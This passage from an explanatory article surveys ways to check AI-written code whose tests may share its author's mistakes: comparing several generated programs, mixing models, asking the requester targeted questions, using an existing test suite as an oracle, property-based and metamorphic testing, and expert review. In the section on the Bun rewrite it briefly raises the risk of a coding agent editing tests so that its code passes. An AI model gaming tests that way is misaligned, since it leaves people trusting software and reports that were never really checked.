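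In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 18 of 48 AI-written programs failed on exactly the same 419 of a million inputs. If a tester compares one of these 18 with a program outside the group, a difference should appear after about 2,400 random tests. But 17 of the other 47 programs are in the group, and a comparison with one of them would probably never reveal the mistake, because the programs answer only yes or no, so two wrong answers match.

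Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, used disagreement to find unclear requirements. Their example is a request to "sort a list of elements" that does not specify ascending or descending order. The system works in four steps:

1. It asks a model for difficult test inputs and produces more by making small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
2. It has the model write several programs and runs them all on these inputs.
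3. If the outputs differ, it has the model compare the programs, work out what is unclear and write a question for the user.
4. It adds the user's answer to the requirement, and the model writes the final program.

When ten people used the system with GPT-4, the model's success rate on a checked version of MBPP rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. With simulated answers, its average over four benchmarks rose from 68.0% to 75.8%. The models are now old and the tasks were short, but the method avoids a problem that persisted in later models. When Yang and colleagues asked models whether a requirement was ambiguous, only about half of the warnings were correct, whichever model they used. Two programs with different outputs at least give the user a specific case to examine.

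A difference between the programs may still have nothing to do with the requirement. If four programs handle an empty list and the fifth crashes, the fifth probably has a bug, and asking the user about it would waste her time.

### How many faults does disagreement reveal?

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, gave the idea a mathematical basis. They define incoherence as the chance that two programs, generated separately for the same task, give different outputs on a random input. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. The chance of a difference therefore can't exceed the first program's chance of being wrong plus the second's:

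incoherence ≤ 2 × error rate

If a model's programs differ on 10% of inputs, its error rate on that task is at least 5%. Valentin and colleagues conclude that the method never raises a false alarm. That is true if each input has only one correct output. If the shop's owner would accept either of two results, a difference doesn't prove that a program is wrong, but it does show that her requirement doesn't specify which one to produce.

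The team tested 16 models, generating ten programs per task and running them on 1,000 inputs. Disagreement flagged 69% of the MBPP tasks on which a program made an error, and 66% of those on HumanEval. For GPT-4o, they also varied the number of programs:

| Programs per task | Cost for 426 MBPP tasks | Tasks with errors flagged, MBPP | Tasks with errors flagged, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.76 | 40% | 33% |
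| 5 | $4.40 | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | $8.81 | 72% | 70% |
| 25 | $22.03 | 77% | 83% |
| 50 | $43.95 | 81% | 82% |

Most of the benefit came from the first ten programs, which cost about two cents per task. Extra inputs don't add to the model's fees, but increasing them from 100 to 10,000 raised detection on MBPP only from 68% to 74%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased detection more, from 54% to 81%. Some of that gain may come from new mistakes that the higher temperature caused, since a fault that only one program has is easy to flag.

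A team can also look for conflicting interpretations of the requirements before anyone writes code. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a model translated each of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine into formal logic five times, and a solver checked whether the translations meant the same thing. This flagged 12 requirements. In one recurring problem, the text gives one threshold for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another for "200 to 400", so both thresholds apply at exactly 200.

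After the system clarified the wording, all five translations agreed for every requirement. This agreement shows only that the text now has one reading, which may not be the one the machine's designers wanted. *Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling* (2026) warns that a model can write a fluent clarification without a good reason to prefer one interpretation.

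### When all the programs take the same reading

Suppose a requirement has two readings, and each program independently takes the wrong one with probability q. Five programs disagree unless all five take the same reading:

P(disagreement) = 1 − q⁵ − (1 − q)⁵

| Chance that a program takes the wrong reading | Five programs disagree | All five take the wrong reading |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | almost never |
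| 50% | 94% | 3% |
| 80% | 67% | 33% |
| 95% | 23% | 77% |
| 99% | 5% | 95% |

The method works best when the model doesn't strongly favor one reading, and worst when it usually follows the wrong one. The chance of disagreement is 23% in both the first and fourth rows, but when the programs agree, they are nearly always right in the first case and nearly always wrong in the fourth. A user who sees only the agreement can't tell which case she is in. Generating 20 programs raises the chance of disagreement to 64% when the model follows the wrong reading 95% of the time, but only to 18% when it does so 99% of the time.

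Valentin and colleagues found that even when all ten programs for a task agreed on every input, their outputs were wrong on an average of 19% of inputs for MBPP and 5% for HumanEval. The averages over all tasks were 30% and 11%, so agreement was a sign of fewer errors but did not rule them out. Some of these errors may come from vague MBPP descriptions that the reference program implements differently.

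Programs from a second model help if that model tends to read the requirements differently. Suppose model A takes the wrong reading 95% of the time and model B 50% of the time. In a set of five programs from A, at least one disagrees with the others 23% of the time. Replacing two of the five with programs from B raises this to 79%. If B also took the wrong reading 95% of the time, the rate would stay at 23%.

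In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of mixing programs from two small models, GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B, on easy contest problems. They generated six programs per problem and looked at the problems where at least three were wrong. Five or more of the six programs shared the same wrong behavior on 31% of these problems when all six came from GLM4-9B, 49% when all six came from Qwen3-8B, and 6% when three came from each model.

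Part of this drop comes from the counting method. A problem is included even if all three GLM programs are right and all three Qwen programs are wrong, but five programs cannot share a wrong behavior when only three are wrong. The 6% figure therefore combines cases where the models made different mistakes with cases where one model was right. Both kinds of case produce a useful warning, but the figure does not measure how often the two models make the same mistake.

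To turn disagreement into a score, Wei and colleagues group programs that give identical outputs and calculate the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p(s) × log p(s)

Here p(s) is the share of programs in group s. If a model always writes programs with the same behavior, its entropy is 0, whether the programs are right or wrong. If a second model is just as consistent but its programs behave differently, half of the combined programs fall into each group and the entropy rises to log 2, or about 0.69. The entropy rises only because the models differ, so two models with the same blind spot would still have an entropy of 0.

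A second check also depends on which inputs the tester tries. Programs that use different time zones for the coupon give different results only in the last seven hours of its validity, which is just under 1% of March. Ten random purchase times would miss those hours about 91% of the time, while 1,000 would almost certainly include some. The tester also has to record the right output. *Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling* acknowledges that its method, which compares simulated business processes, finds only ambiguities that affect the outcomes it monitors. A tester who compared only the shop's monthly sales might not notice a few refused coupons.

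### Asking the person who wants the feature

If the requirement leaves something out, more programs can at best reveal the gap, and someone who knows what the feature is for has to fill it. The experiment by Fang and colleagues suggests that this works well once the right question is asked. When the models received every missing detail as a question with its answer, they did almost as well as with the full description.

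The models often didn't think to ask about missing details, and how often they asked depended on the kind of detail. Three of five models asked about missing units in 67% of cases and about missing numerical precision in every case, though there were probably only a few such cases, since the three models had identical scores. No model asked about a missing comparison rule, such as how to break a tie, in more than 12.5% of cases. With a standard list of questions about units, ties, time zones and whether a range includes its endpoints, the check would not depend on the model noticing what was missing.

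The form of the question also matters. If asked "Is the deadline clear?", the shop's owner may say yes because it is clear to her. Asking whether the coupon should work for a customer who pays at 18:00 on the last day gives her a specific case to decide. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) suggests, as one option, asking people to judge such cases before they see what the agent recommends, because otherwise they may just agree with it.

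The same paper proposes that agents should also ask when a case comes up in use that earlier answers do not cover. If nobody is available to answer, it would limit the agent to reversible actions, such as work in an isolated copy of the system. An agent unsure about the coupon could finish the feature in a test copy of the shop but not switch it on for customers. This protects customers but delays the feature, and every question also takes some of the owner's time.

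### An existing program as the judge

When AI-written code replaces an older program, the older program or its tests can supply the expected results, so neither the new code's author nor its tester has to work them out from an ambiguous requirement.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large project of this kind. Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work of moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the project's success.

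The main oracle was Bun's own test suite. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls it crucial that the tests were in TypeScript, a third language. Tests written in Zig might have depended on the old program's internals, but the TypeScript tests could check the behavior of either version. This let a harness automate much of the initial rewrite by having the model work on the code, run the tests and try again.

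Sumner also checked how closely the new code matched the original. For most of the 11 days he describes, he read the agents' output himself and had Claude change the process when he found problems. The project is a good example of using an existing test suite as an oracle, but it can't show how well the tests would have worked without him.

Such tests protect only the behavior they cover, and if a test treats a fault in the old program as correct, the new program has to reproduce that fault to pass. The agent also must not be able to change the tests to make its code pass. The method takes little extra work if the old program and its tests already exist, but it helps little with a new feature. Replaying purchases from a coupon's last evening would expose the time zone fault if the shop's previous checkout handled coupons correctly, but a shop that has never offered coupons has no such purchases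 to replay.

### Testing without knowing the exact answer

A tester can also check a general property that every correct output must have. For example, a sorted list must be in order and must contain every item from the original the same number of times. If a program turns 3, 1, 2, 2 into 1, 2, 3, the result is in order but is missing a 2. Nobody has to write an expected result for each list, so a tool can test the program on thousands of random lists, a method called property-based testing.

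In metamorphic testing, the tester checks a relation between two outputs. This could catch the circle mistake in the interceptor programs. If three points fit inside a circle, so does every point in the triangle they form. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 5) fit inside a circle of radius 6, and (5, 1) lies inside their triangle, so (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) must fit too. A program that uses the circumcircle accepts the first set and rejects the second, because the circumcircle's radius rises from 5 to 13. The tester can tell that the program is wrong without knowing the formula for either circle.

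The tester has to choose a relation that the fault breaks. Rotating all three points would not reveal the circle mistake, because it leaves both circles the same size. In the coupon example, a tester might require that a coupon accepted at one time would also have been accepted an hour earlier, if its period had begun by then. The faulty program passes that test because its only mistake is ending the period too soon.

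Ammann and Knight used related inputs in another way, which they called data diversity. They proposed that a program whose output fails a check should run again on a slightly different but equivalent input. Radar readings are imprecise, so they moved each point by a small fixed distance in a random direction. Let p be the program's failure rate and Q the chance that it fails again on a changed input. With n retries, the failure rate becomes:

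P(failure) = p × E[Qⁿ]

The average, E, is needed because Q differs between failing inputs. Ammann and Knight tried this on seven faults from the 1986 interceptor programs, with coordinates between −40 and 40. Four faults caused almost no failures after one retry, even when the points moved by only 0.001. With three retries and moves of 0.1, two others caused 3% and 7% as many failures as before, but the last still caused 75% as many.

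These figures assume a check that recognizes every wrong output, which a checker that shares the author's mistake cannot do. Small changes to an input help only if the failing inputs fall within a narrow range. Moving a coupon purchase from 18:00 to 18:01 does not help, because the program refuses the coupon for seven hours.

Changing the environment can reveal a fault that small changes to the input miss. Suppose a test wrongly expects the program to refuse the coupon at 18:00 Los Angeles time. The test passes on a machine set to UTC, but fails on one set to Los Angeles time because the same program accepts the coupon there. The failure gives somebody a reason to check the expected result. Varying the date, language settings and operating system works the same way. This mainly takes machine time, and it does not reveal faults that behave the same in every environment.

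None of the experiments discussed here measures how many shared AI faults these tests catch, so the case for the tests rests on how they work. The tests still depend on somebody thinking of a useful property or setting. A team that keeps a standard list of these depends less on whoever writes the tests for a particular feature.

### Review by somebody who knows the subject

A person who knows the business can notice a requirement that nobody wrote down. Hamidi and colleagues found low detection rates and concluded that people still need to check the expected results in AI-written tests. The earlier studies suggest that a person's errors overlap less with a model's than two models' errors overlap with each other, but those studies did not test reviewers with special knowledge of what the software was for.

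Expert time is expensive, and reading all the code is often impossible. Willison quotes Sumner asking how anyone reviews a change of about a million lines. Showing the reviewer a short list of inputs and results is more practical. The owner of the shop may not read Python, but she would probably object to the line "18:00 on 31 March: refused", which a programmer who knows nothing about the shop might accept.

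The reviewer can only judge the cases on the list. If the model that wrote the feature also chooses the examples, it may leave out the same case it missed when writing the code. Adding inputs for which several programs gave different results, and inputs just before and after every limit, makes the list less dependent on that model.

The table shows which shared cause each method can remove and how the coupon fault could still get through:

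| Method | Shared cause it can remove | How the coupon fault could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests without seeing the code | Copying from faulty code | The tester also assumes server time |
| A checker from another model family | Mistakes peculiar to one family | The other model prefers the same reading |
| Comparing several programs | Misreadings that only some programs have | Every program uses server time |
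| Questions to the owner | Gaps and ambiguities in the requirement | Nobody asks about the time zone |
| Comparison with a trusted program | A misreading common to the new code and its tests | The old program has the same fault, or no coupons |
| Properties and relations | Wrong expected results | The property holds under both readings |
| Varied environments | The same clock, settings or operating system | No test makes a purchase near the deadline |
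| Review by somebody who knows the shop | Missing knowledge of the business | The examples leave out the last evening |
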